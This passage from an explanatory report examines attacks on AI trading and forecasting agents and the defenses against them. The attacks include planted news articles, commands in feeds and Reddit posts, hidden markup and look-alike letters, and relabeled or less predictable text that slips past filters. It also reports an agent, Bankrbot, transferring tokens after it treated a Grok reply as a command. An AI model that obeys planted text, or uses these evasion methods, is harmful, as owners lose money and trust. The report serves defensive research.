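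Commands also do more damage when the attacker has deeper access. When the researchers rewrote the adaptive agent's instructions to reverse its reading of market signals, it made 391 trades instead of 47, and its return fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percent. Someone who can only post text in a feed cannot edit those instructions directly.

### Articles planted for later searches

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports the forecasting experiment mentioned earlier, in which articles added to a searchable collection shifted the systems' predictions. These systems estimate the probability of an event, as many trading agents do before deciding on an order.

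The researchers chose 500 yes-or-no questions, mostly from prediction markets, whose answers were already known, and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, a forecasting system searched the collection for articles published before the forecast, rated them for relevance, summarized the most relevant, produced five estimates and took the median as its forecast. The system used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

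The attacker added articles written by a language model but could not access the search program or the queries the system sent it. Forecasts were eligible if they started on the side of the 50 percent line that the attacker did not want. One article per question moved 56 percent of eligible forecasts across the line, three moved 70 percent, five moved 74 percent and ten moved 89 percent.

Some of those forecasts would have moved anyway. When the same system ran twice on clean data, 12 percent of forecasts crossed the line by chance. Adding five articles that favored neither answer moved 30 percent of forecasts toward yes, because these small models tended to raise their estimates when they found more coverage. Subtracting the effect of these balanced articles leaves a net effect of 44 percentage points for five false articles. Lu and Zhang ran no comparison with just one balanced article,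 so the net effect of one false article is less certain.

The relevance check made manipulation easier. On a scale of 1 to 6, the system gave planted articles an average relevance score of 5.8 and genuine articles 3.4, because the attacker had written the planted ones to fit the question. A forecaster that kept only the most relevant articles was more accurate on clean data but easier to manipulate.

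The publisher's name had almost no effect. The same articles shifted forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. This seems to conflict with the wording test, in which removing a source cut success to zero. The two experiments differ in the model, the task and the length of the text, but Lu and Zhang's experiment covers 500 questions, so it is the better guide to whether a model gives any weight to a publisher's name.

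### Counting a success

The success rates above come from different formulas. Let c be the agent's decision on clean text, a its decision under attack and t the action the attacker wants. Wang and Saxena and Liu and colleagues count any change:

any-change rate = (number of decisions with a ≠ c) ÷ (all attacked decisions)

Na and colleagues count only changes to the attacker's target, and they leave out decisions that were already there:

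targeted rate = (number with c ≠ t and a = t) ÷ (number with c ≠ t)

Lu and Zhang apply the second idea to probabilities. A forecast counts if it starts on the wrong side of 50 percent, and the attack succeeds if it crosses. They then subtract the effect of neutral articles:

net rate = (rate with false articles) − (rate with neutral articles)

Suppose an agent owns 100 shares in each of ten companies, and an attacker wants it to sell all of them.

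| Company | Clean text | Neutral article added | False report added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy 50 | Buy 50 | Sell 100 |
| B | Buy 50 | Buy 50 | Hold |
| C | Buy 50 | Buy 50 | Buy 20 |
| D | Hold | Sell 100 | Sell 100 |
| E | Hold | Hold | Sell 100 |
| F | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| G | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| H | Hold | Hold | Buy 10 |
| I | Sell 100 | Sell 100 | Sell 100 |
| J | Sell 100 | Sell 100 | Sell 100 |

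Six of the ten decisions (A, B, C, D, E and H) differ from the clean ones in the action or the number of shares, so the any-change rate is 60 percent. If only a change of action counts, C is excluded and the rate is 50 percent. The targeted rate excludes I and J, where the agent was selling anyway, and counts A, D and E, which gives three out of eight, or 37.5 percent. The neutral article also made the agent sell D, a rate of one in eight, or 12.5 percent. Subtracting this from the targeted rate gives a net rate of 25 percent.

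Each formula has a flaw. The any-change rate counts H as a success even though the agent bought shares the attacker wanted it to sell. The targeted rate counts B as a failure, although a canceled purchase helps someone betting on a lower price. Only the net rate excludes D, where any article about the company might have led to a sale.

Whether success is measured by action or by share count makes little difference in Wang and Saxena's data, because 95 percent of their successful attacks changed the action. Their 61.7 percent success rate was therefore measured in roughly the same way as Liu and colleagues' 26.67 percent, and most of the difference must come from the attacks, the agents and the markets. Na and colleagues found rates of about 20 percent for fabricated news, but they used a stricter count, which explains part of the gap from 61.7 percent. Yan and colleagues report returns and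 measures of risk but no success rate.

### Changed decisions and lost money

Na and colleagues separately estimated how much money an attack costs the owner, which none of these rates measures. They started with $100,000 in an account that holds either a single asset or cash, and replayed the clean decisions over the quarter. Then they replaced only one day's decision with the attacked one and compared the final balances.

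| Attack | Decisions moved to the target | Average change in balance per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override added to the risk manager's input | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| One researcher in the team's debate turned into a biased advocate | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Commands in Reddit posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| Fabricated news articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader's objective reversed | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

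Only the Reddit commands and the fabricated articles arrive through a feed. The other three attacks need access to an agent's instructions or input inside the system. The override attack succeeded about twice as often as the biased-researcher attack but cost the owner less money per attempt. Reversing the trader's objective usually lost money when it worked, but a few large gains made the average positive.

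The zeros in the last column follow from how the account works. If it is already fully invested, an attack that turns a hold into a buy counts as a success but changes nothing. A forced sale matters only until the agent next decides to buy. If the agent sells at Tuesday's close and buys back at Wednesday's, a 0.5 percent price move in between means the owner either misses a gain of about $500 or avoids a loss of the same size. Over many days, these effects largely cancel.

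A longer campaign can reduce returns much more. Na and colleagues ran the two feed attacks every day for the quarter, pushing the agents to buy. Returns fell by 1.5 to 12.4 percentage points, depending on the attack and on how the team of agents reached its decisions. The simulation left out trading fees, which would add to the cost of any attack that makes an agent trade more often.

Even a long campaign of planted text may leave the account's owner richer. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks, in accounts that started with $10,000. A single false report made little difference. Repeated false good news left the average account with $1,309 more than it would have had without the attack, and repeated false bad news left it with $309 less. Most of the gain came from Micron, whose price rose steeply; without Micron, the average gain from false good news was $590. The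 maximum drawdown also grew by 7.9 percentage points on average, so the owners took on extra risk they hadn't chosen.

In the Bitcoin experiment, the three comparison attacks unexpectedly raised the agent's return. The agent earned 23.5 percent on clean news, 22.3 percent under the attack by Liu and colleagues, and between 39.9 and 52.7 percent under the comparison attacks. The most profitable attack changed only 10 of the 60 decisions. A few altered trades on days of large price moves could explain the gain, but could as easily have caused a heavy loss.

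Planted text can improve forecasts when it happens to push toward the right answer. Lu and Zhang measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In their main test, five false articles pushed each forecast toward the opposite answer. The score of the better of their two Qwen-based forecasters went from 0.184 to 0.372, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. But when every planted article argued for no, its score improved slightly, to 0.177, because the answer to about 85 percent of the questions turned out to be no.

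An owner therefore learns little about an agent's resistance from whether it made money during an attack, and more from the size of the position it took. If an attacker induces a $16,000 order like those in Wang and Saxena's backtest and the stock then falls 10 percent, the owner of a $10,000 account loses $1,600, or 16 percent of the account.

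## Cleaning text and separating instructions from evidence

Text from a feed can go through three treatments before it influences a trade. A program cleans it of hidden text so that the model reads the same words a person would. To guard against planted commands, a separate model without tools turns it into a short record in a fixed format. Filters hold back items that look planted. A believable false report can still get through all three.

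### Cleaning the text

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured the possible effects of leaving text uncleaned. Their trading system followed ten large US stocks and combined a price forecast with a language model's score of each headline's tone. Each attack altered headlines about one stock on one day. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with near-identical Cyrillic ones, and the other added a negative phrase in markup that browsers do not display.

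The researchers tried both attacks on every stock and day in a 14-month backtest. Look-alike letters kept FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, from matching 99 percent of the headlines to the right company, so the system ignored them. Hidden phrases reversed the tone score of 66 percent of the headlines. Without an attack, the system returned 19.2 percent. Look-alike letters cut that by 3.7 percentage points on average, and hidden text by 3.2. The worst case, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, cut it by 17.7 points. The backtest measured total return over the 14 months, although the abstract describes the 17.7-point loss as annual.

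That worst case overstates the value of one day's headlines. A version of the system that read no news returned 7.9 percent, while the full system returned about 1.5 percent under the Tesla attack. One changed trade altered the cash available for later ones, so the result depends on a single simulated history. The average loss is also suspiciously large, at a third of what all the news added over 14 months. The clean run may have been lucky. The rates at which the model misread headlines do not depend on market luck, so they are the better reason to clean text.

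Other models did better, though unevenly. Look-alike letters cut correct matching from 97 to 88 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 94.5 to 50 percent for GPT-5. Newer models may resist more of these tricks, but cleaning is still worth doing because it is fast. The researchers' program took less than a tenth of a second per headline to reverse all the substitutions they had used.

Common scrapers, the programs that extract text from web pages, leave much of this cleaning to the agent's owner. In mid-2025, Rizvani and colleagues tested four of them. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, newspaper3k removed some of it, and none of the four converted look-alike letters. They also surveyed 27 finance practitioners. Nineteen said it was at least somewhat common for firms in their industry to use AI for news-driven trading, and 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated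 news could mislead such a system into a wrong trade. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the question covered any manipulated news, so the survey doesn't show that hidden text is common. Sixteen said data vendors prepare the news they use. An owner who buys news should ask the vendor what it removes.

A cleaning program should first save the original item with its source and arrival time, so that someone can investigate a bad trade later. It should then discard any text that a reader would not see in a browser. Searching for markup that hides text will miss text that an attacker has made too small to see or almost the same color as the background. Comparing the extracted words with an image of the page catches more of these cases, although software that reads text from images makes mistakes.

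The program then matches each company name to an identifier, such as its stock ticker. Replacing every look-alike character can damage genuine text. For example, a vertical bar can stand in for a lowercase L, but Rizvani and colleagues found a real headline about J.P. Morgan that used the bar as a separator. The program can avoid this damage by converting look-alikes only in a temporary copy, which it compares with a list of company names converted the same way. If a name matches only after conversion, the program should hold the item for inspection, because a genuine publisher has little reason to mix alphabets inside a company's name. It should also hold items that seem to concern a company but match no name on the list, because silently dropping them would let an attacker hide true news from the agent.

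The last step puts every number in one format and every list in a fixed order. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied a related kind of agent, which sets a product's price in a simulated market with one or two competitors. Their attacker changed how competitors' prices appeared, for example by writing them in words, or changed the order of the entries. They tracked the firms' profits with an index:

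index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is negative when firms earn less than they would under ordinary competition, 0 when they earn the same, and 1 when they earn as much as a joint monopoly. Format changes raised it from −1.19 to 0.09 on average for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Writing prices in words lowered it from 0.59 to −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

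These shifts are only weak evidence that format matters. With no attack, the same Llama model scored −1.19 in one set of runs and 0.79 in another, a larger gap than the format changes produced. Some formats also changed the information by rounding prices or showing extra digits. Commentary had a much clearer effect. One sentence about weakening demand lowered GPT-4o's index from 0.61 to −1.88, and a cleaning program that deleted the sentence brought it back to 0.08. The deletion removed nothing useful, because demand in the simulation never changed. A trading agent cannot discard commentary so freely, since a report of weakening demand may be true and worth trading on. Converting all numbers to a single format has almost no downside.

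### Keeping commands away from tools

Cleaned text can still contain a visible command. The simplest defense is to leave the text in the prompt and mark it as untrusted. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the text. Both rely on the model to treat marked text as untrusted.

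Marking untrusted text may not stop a model from obeying commands planted in it. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of marking on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Planted commands succeeded against Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, in 39.5 percent of cases without a defense and 43.9 percent with marking. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text lowered the rate only to 34.1 percent. Training the model to ignore embedded commands worked far better. Larger models may follow the marks more reliably, but an owner should not rely on marking alone to prevent a headline from triggering an order.

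Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. A trading agent cannot fully comply, because its purpose is to let news trigger orders. But its owner can apply the principle to everything else the agent might do, such as transferring money, running code or changing its own settings, and can restrict how news triggers orders.

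One defense is for the agent to commit to a list of steps before it reads any news. For example, it might plan to fetch Apple's prices and news and then place at most one order for Apple. A command planted in the news cannot add a transfer or a trade in another stock. It can still influence whether the agent buys or sells, because the agent makes that choice after reading.

Another pattern, map-reduce, gives each article to a separate model call that may return only a restricted answer, such as positive, neutral or negative. Ordinary code combines the answers, so no article can affect how the model reads another. Lu and Zhang tested a similar arrangement on their forecasting systems, making one forecast per article and taking the median. With one planted article, forecasts changed sides only slightly more often than by chance. With five, the planted articles usually formed a majority, and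 52 percent of eligible forecasts changed sides, compared with 74 percent without the defense. The planted articles contained no commands, so separating them could only limit how much each one counted.

The two-model pattern separates reading from acting. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads text from a feed, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer must either fit a fixed format or stay in a variable that the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Ordinary software carries the values between the two models.

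CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model turns the owner's request into a short program. An interpreter runs it, records where each value came from and checks the owner's policies before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted commands in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks. However, the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

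The tracking can be as simple as two labels, trusted and untrusted, as in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The rule for combining them is:

result = trusted, if every input and every condition behind the step is trusted; otherwise untrusted

Under this rule, untrusted text stays untrusted after processing. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. An action is untrusted too if its condition depends on untrusted text. For example, if a program sells 100 shares whenever the news is negative, the order is untrusted even though the owner chose the number 100.

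A system that refused every order based on untrusted text would never trade on news. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a controlled exception called endorsement, in which the system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one defined purpose. In an example from *Trident* (2026), the system accepts a payment amount from an untrusted invoice only if it is below a cap. The owner of a trading agent could similarly let an untrusted report trigger a small sale but never a transfer. The "untrusted" label determines which limits the software applies and does not indicate whether the report is true.

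Nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so a single trust label has to cover the whole output. If a model reads ten verified filings and one anonymous post, its answer counts as untrusted, even if it ignored the post. This is a practical reason to process items separately.

### One headline through a fixed form

Suppose a news service delivers a headline saying that, according to Reuters, the fictional company Tarnwick Foods has delayed opening a warehouse. The quarantined model reads the headline and fills in the first three fields of a form, and the receiving software adds the time.

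| Field | Permitted values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 500 companies on the owner's list | Tarnwick Foods |
| Event | 20 types of event | Facility delay |
| Claimed source | Nine named publishers or "other" | Reuters |
| Time received | Set by the receiving software | 09:42 |

Software rejects any entry outside the permitted values and passes the record to the trading model, which never receives the headline. Apart from the time, only 100,000 different records are possible (500 × 20 × 10), and none contains a sentence that could command the model. Adding a free-text summary would remove this protection, because the summary could contain a planted command.

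Now suppose the article also contains a command telling AI systems to buy the stock. The quarantined model has no tool for placing orders, so the command can do harm only by making the model fill in the form wrongly, perhaps by recording a takeover instead of a delay. The attacker could have produced the same record by publishing a false takeover story, so isolation reduces a planted command to roughly the power of a false report. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about an agent that sorts invoices, where a malicious file can at worst pass as an invoice, which a fake invoice could do anyway.

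A wrongly completed form is a realistic risk. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an attacking program could revise its commands up to 64 times in response to an agent's behavior. Against GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, and 29 percent when they had to make the agent change something in its environment. Removing the quarantined model's tools blocks the second kind of attack but not the first, more successful kind.

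The form does not protect the trading model if the warehouse delay never happened. The quarantined model fills in the same entries, and each one accurately describes the headline, so the software finds no violation. The trading model then receives a well-formed record of a false event. The source field shows only that the headline mentions Reuters.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, reach a similar verdict on CaMeL. They credit it with full protection against planted commands and forbidden data flows, but none against text that distorts the agent's judgment. They would require:

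J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the agent's decision, q the owner's request, d the text it must read and δ an addition that does not change the correct answer. For example, inserting self-praise into a research paper should not raise the score a reviewing agent gives it.

This definition is hard to apply to a fabricated report. If "correct" means the best decision given the text, a false bankruptcy report changes the correct answer, so the requirement does not apply. If it means the best decision given the facts, the requirement applies, but an agent that has only the text cannot meet it. Qu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL assumes its tools are trustworthy, so it would not protect a trading agent from a data service that returns false prices.

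The form also loses detail. A one-week delay and a one-year delay produce the same record unless the owner adds a field for the delay's length. Each new field makes the record more useful but also gives an attacker more values to choose from.

The value of isolation depends on what the agent can do. If it can only buy and sell a short list of stocks, a planted command achieves little that a false report could not. If it can also move money or run code, isolation prevents the most dangerous kind of attack. Bankrbot, for example, transferred tokens after treating a public reply from Grok as a command. A rule that marked Grok's replies as untrusted and barred untrusted text from starting transfers would have prevented that loss.

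### Filters for commands

An injection detector is a model that reads an item and estimates whether it contains a planted command. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained a command. Most of the commands came from live websites. This table shows the share of commands caught, calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report for pages in HTML, the code of a web page.

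| Detector | Commands caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector trained on such pairs | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |

The small detector performs best, but when attacks are rare, most of the pages it flags are clean. If one page in 1,000 contains a planted command, it flags about 14 clean pages for each page with a planted command. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.4 percent when the same pages were supplied as Markdown, a simpler text format. News feeds may produce fewer false alarms than general web pages, which contain many legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text.

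Detection needs its own step, rather than being left to the trading model, and that step has to block any item it flags. In 74 percent of the cases where a model in these tests followed a planted command during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate check.

Blocking suspicious text can also keep the agent from completing its tasks. In the AgentDojo tests by Dhouib and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard 2 detector cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5 to 16.1 percent. But the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0 to 42.9 percent, probably because the filter withheld useful text along with the commands. If a trading agent's filter drops whole pages, an attacker could hide a true report by posting a command in the comments below it. It is safer to cut out the flagged passage and hold the rest for review.

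### Filters for false reports

A fake-news classifier learns from stories that people have labeled true or false, then scores new stories by how closely they resemble the false ones. It can catch recycled hoaxes and clumsy writing. But an attacker with a similar classifier can test drafts and publish only those that pass, much as Liu and colleagues' program kept only the edits that got past a detector.

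Perplexity filtering looks for signs that a language model wrote the text. Perplexity measures how predictable each word is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(word given the words before it))

A perplexity of 3 means the text was as predictable as if the model were choosing among three equally likely words at each step. Text from a language model tends to score low because these models usually pick likely words.

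In Lu and Zhang's experiment, planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for genuine news. A perplexity filter that blocked 5 percent of genuine articles caught every planted one. The researchers then made the planted articles' wording less predictable, which raised their median perplexity to 5.8. The same filter caught only 31 percent of these, and the rest still pushed 67 percent of eligible forecasts across the 50 percent line, compared with 75 percent without the filter.

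Even the first result concerned who wrote the articles, not whether they were true. The filter could therefore pass a hoax written by a person and block genuine press releases that a company drafted with a language model.

### What wording can reveal

Wang and Saxena's argument that a filter cannot separate true and false reports with the same wording can be made exact. Let g(x) be the share of genuine reports with wording x, p(x) the share of planted reports with that wording, and b(x) the chance that the filter blocks it. Adding up over all wordings gives:

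detection rate = Σ p(x) × b(x)

false-positive rate = Σ g(x) × b(x)

detection rate − false-positive rate = Σ [p(x) − g(x)] × b(x)

If planted reports copy the wording of genuine ones perfectly, p(x) equals g(x) everywhere and the difference is zero. If 40 genuine reports and 10 planted ones arrive in identical form, a filter that blocks eight of the planted reports, or 80 percent, also blocks 32 genuine ones. A better model cannot improve on this, because the formula holds for any filter that examines only wording. Wang and Saxena want defenses tested at a stated false-positive rate for the same reason.

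The difference can be large when the copies are imperfect. In the perplexity experiment, it was 95 percentage points at first and 26 after the researchers changed the planted articles. The small model that wrote the articles also made factual errors, such as giving a sports team's record for a season that had not begun. A filter with calendar data can catch such errors, but it is then using information from outside the text.

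Even planted commands, which are usually easier to tell from genuine news, can share its wording. A news story about an attack on AI agents may quote the attacker's command, and a detector could block the story because of the quote.

Wording can still help an agent decide how cautious to be. If nine out of ten anonymous posts about an executive's arrest turn out to be false, the agent should hesitate to act on any of them, even though no filter can pick out the true one. The owner would miss some genuine early warnings but avoid many false ones. To identify the true reports, the agent needs information from outside the text, and a publisher's name helps only if software can verify it.

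## Verifying where a report came from

The form for the Tarnwick Foods story recorded only a claimed source. A provenance check verifies who published a report, using evidence that an attacker cannot fake by putting a name in the text. The owner can add a field to the form for the verified origin, which the receiving software fills in and the model cannot change. This table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

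| Check | What it proves | Delay | Genuine news it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name in the text | Nothing | None | None |
| Domain allow-list | The page came from an approved website | A second or two | Small outlets, local papers, eyewitnesses |
| Authenticated commercial feed | The vendor sent the item | The time editors need to confirm a story | Anything the vendor does not carry |
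| Filing fetched from the SEC's database | Someone with the filer's login submitted it | Up to four business days for most major events | Anything a company need not file |
| Cryptographic signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this exact content | A fraction of a second | Almost all news text, because few publishers sign it |

### Names and allow-lists

An allow-list admits only publishers the owner has approved. Lu and Zhang tested one on their forecasting system. Their news collection covered about 10,600 publishers, and the list kept the 2,000 that appeared most often. When they planted five false articles per question under the names of obscure publishers, the filter removed the articles' effect, and forecasts crossed the 50 percent line in 14 percent of eligible cases, about as often as by chance. The filter did not reduce accuracy on clean data, where the Brier score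 was 0.248 with it and 0.250 without it.

The researchers then relabeled the same articles with the names of approved outlets, and the filter gave no protection. The attack moved 77 percent of eligible forecasts, compared with 74 percent in the undefended system.

The filter failed because it relied on the publisher field, which in a crawled collection can hold whatever a page declares about itself. Some articles also declared publication dates as late as 2029, though the collection ended in September 2025. Lu and Zhang conclude that a source filter needs signed feeds or verified domains.

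Software can verify a domain by fetching the page directly over an encrypted connection. The website presents a certificate, which an outside authority issues only to someone who controls the domain. An attacker can type "Reuters" on any page but would have to break into Reuters' website to publish there. If a data tool delivers a story under Reuters' name, the software can follow the link, compare the full domain with the approved one and confirm that the same story appears there. If the tool supplies no link, or a paywall blocks the page, the software leaves the verified origin blank.

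Many reputable websites also host press releases, sponsored articles and readers' comments. Where possible, the list should therefore approve particular sections of a site.

An allow-list probably hurts a trading agent more than it hurt Lu and Zhang's forecasters. Their questions came from prediction platforms, which tend to cover widely reported events. The first true report of a fire at a small manufacturer may come from a local paper that the agent's owner never thought to approve.

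### Whether models weigh the source

Owners would need these checks less if models discounted unreliable publishers on their own, but the evidence conflicts. The publisher's name made almost no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecasters, while removing the named source from the arrest report stopped it from working on Wang and Saxena's agent. These results suggest that a trading agent weighs attribution that a forecaster ignores.

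The two teams changed different things, which may explain the conflict. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher of the whole article, while Wang and Saxena removed a source cited inside the story, such as "federal investigators". A model that gives more weight to claims attributed to a source, but ignores who published the article, would produce both results.

Lu and Zhang's forecasters may also never have seen the publisher's name. The system first condenses the articles into bullet points, which can easily omit the publisher. Lu and Zhang report that the model's reasoning never took the publisher into account, but this would be true whether the model saw the name and didn't use it or never saw it. In one example, five fabricated articles raised the forecast probability of the cryptocurrency company Tether becoming insolvent from 15 to 95 percent. The model described such articles as "recent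 confirmed developments".

How each team measured the effect also matters. A forecast can move by a single point, but a trading decision either changes or stays the same. If the arrest report was only just strong enough to change the decision, weakening a 30-word post in any way could have reversed it, while an average over hundreds of forecasts would hardly move.

The most likely explanation seems to be that a publisher differs from a source inside the story, and that the all-or-nothing measure exaggerates the effect. At least one newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, does not need a named source, since it usually sold when given an unsourced headline about an investigation. A direct test would give one agent the same short report from Reuters, from an unknown blog and with no publisher named, and would keep the publisher's name in the final prompt.

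The trading agent's owner needs to check a report's source outside the model. Accurate publisher labels give no protection if the model ignores them, and if it relies on them, it will also rely on forged ones.

### Feeds, filings and signatures

A commercial news vendor's server identifies itself with a certificate, as a website does, so the owner of the trading software knows that the vendor sent the item. This is valuable for a news agency's own reporting, which editors normally check. The 2013 hoax posted from AP's hacked Twitter account, for example, never appeared on AP's wire. But a feed may also carry unchecked press releases, so the software should record which kind of item it received. The owner has to pay for the subscription and wait the minutes that editors spend confirming a story.

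Company filings are free to fetch from EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The software should check which account submitted a filing as well as which company it concerns, because EDGAR lists an outside bidder's takeover offer among the target company's filings. Software that accepts anything on the target's page could mistake the bidder's claims for the company's own.

Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims attested by the company whose stock is at stake, for example in an EDGAR filing. They acknowledge that this would also rule out true early rumors, and they write that the proposal needs infrastructure that doesn't exist yet. The point about infrastructure seems too pessimistic for US-listed companies, which already report most major events on EDGAR, but it is accurate for most other news.

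Domain and feed checks prove only who delivered the text to the agent. A digital signature stays with the content, so it still works after a story has passed through several data services. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of the content, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then check the result with the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(content))

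result = Verify(public key, hash(content), signature)

A digital signature on a report is either valid or invalid. Changing one character of the content changes the hash and makes the signature invalid. A certificate links the public key to the publisher's name.

The main signature standard for news organizations is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a signed record of origin and editing history to a media file. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers that began with the BBC, Canada's CBC, Germany's WDR and DW, and the French agency AFP. Its certificates confirm an organization's identity and are not a judgment of its editorial position.

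Adoption is still at an early stage. In a July 2026 guide, the IPTC (2026) described media organizations as "exploring" the standard. Much of the newsroom work concerns pictures and video. IPTC's *News organisations gather in Paris to collaborate on securing media provenance* describes a workshop on image metadata held by AFP, the BBC and Media Cluster Norway. CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* lists a project by the European Broadcasting Union and CBC/Radio-Canada that follows footage from Sony cameras through newsroom production. Trading agents read mostly text, so an agent that required signatures today would discard nearly all its news.

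A signature on a photograph doesn't verify the article around it, though readers may trust the article more because of it. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed article previews to 6,114 people and found that provenance labels on the images increased trust in both the image and the news source. An agent's software should mark only the signed file as verified.

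### True origins and false claims

Wang and Saxena warn that "a signature binds origin, not truth". Several hoaxes that moved prices came through genuine channels and would have passed a check of their origin.

On 25 August 2000, the press-release service Internet Wire distributed a fake Emulex press release. It falsely reported that the SEC was investigating Emulex, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company had revised its earnings from a profit to a loss. According to the SEC (2000), the author was Mark Jakob, a former Internet Wire employee. He had shorted 3,000 Emulex shares and had a paper loss of more than $97,000 after the stock rose. He emailed the release to Internet Wire under an alias, claiming to act for Emulex.

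The service issued the release at 9:30 a.m., and another news service ran a headline about it at 10:13. Emulex's stock price fell from $103.94 to $43 in the next 16 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false, and the stock closed at $105.75. Jakob made more than $241,000 from the hoax. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that he received 44 months in prison.

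An agent that checked whether the release came from Internet Wire would have accepted it, even if the agent had also required Internet Wire's signature. Requiring Emulex's own signature would have stopped the release.

The SEC lost control of its X account on 9 January 2024. At 4:11 p.m., a post falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* describes how Eric Council Jr. used a fake ID to obtain a SIM card for the phone number linked to the account. An accomplice then reset the password. According to the SEC (2024), multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, had been off since July 2023, when staff asked X to disable it.

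In January 2024, a hoax post on the SEC's official X account said the agency had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC's correction. The first correction came at 4:26 p.m., from the chair's account. Checking that the post came from the SEC's official account would not have exposed the hoax. The SEC makes its decisions public on its website and uses social media only to amplify them, so software could have looked for the approval there and would not have found it.

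False takeover bids have also appeared on EDGAR. On 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, a 181 percent premium, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*. Avon's stock rose 20 percent. The SEC (2015) traced the filing to Sofia, Bulgaria, and accused the trader Nedko Nedev of making about $5,000 in extra profit by selling Avon contracts at inflated prices. The SEC (2020) dismissed PTG from the case as a fictitious entity. The court ordered Nedev to pay a $470,000 penalty in a default judgment, and two trading firms agreed to pay $1 million without admitting the allegations.

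Robert Murray studied the Avon case before carrying out a similar scheme in 2016, according to a complaint by the SEC (2017). Murray, alone or with others, applied for an EDGAR account in the name of ABM Capital, a sham company. The application used a real executive's name and a fake notary stamp, and EDGAR issued the login that day. The next morning, Murray spent $887 on options that would gain value if Fitbit's stock rose. The account was then used to file an offer to buy Fitbit for $12.50 a share. EDGAR rejected the first attempt because it gave the wrong identification number for Fitbit, but accepted a corrected version five minutes later.

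The filing became public at 10:59 a.m. on 10 November. By 11:10, Fitbit's stock had risen from $8.41 to $9.28, and Murray sold his options for a profit of $3,118. Fitbit announced later that day that it had received no such offer. Murray went to prison, and the SEC charged a second man in 2018 (SEC, *Mark E. Burns, Robert W. Murray*, 2018).

Human traders did not fully believe either bid. Fitbit's rise of 87 cents covered about a fifth of the $4.09 gap between the market price and the offer, and Avon's rise covered about a ninth of its gap. Some of that doubt would apply to any bid, because real offers can fail too. An agent that spends most of its account on the stock after such a filing treats the bid as far more certain than these traders did.

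Even simple checks could have exposed the Eli Lilly and Pentagon hoaxes, because neither came from the organization it concerned. On 10 November 2022, an account with Lilly's name and logo posted that insulin was now free. The 340B Report gives the account's handle as @EliLillyandCo, while the company's real account was @LillyPad. The fake account had a blue check mark. Fortune (2022) explains that the mark had previously indicated a legitimate account but had become part of a paid subscription. Software that relied on the mark would have needed an update as soon as Twitter changed the policy.

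Lilly's stock fell sharply afterward, but Fortune could not establish how much of the fall the post caused. Cardiovascular Business' *Elon Musk and Eli Lilly* notes that other healthcare stocks fell at the same time.

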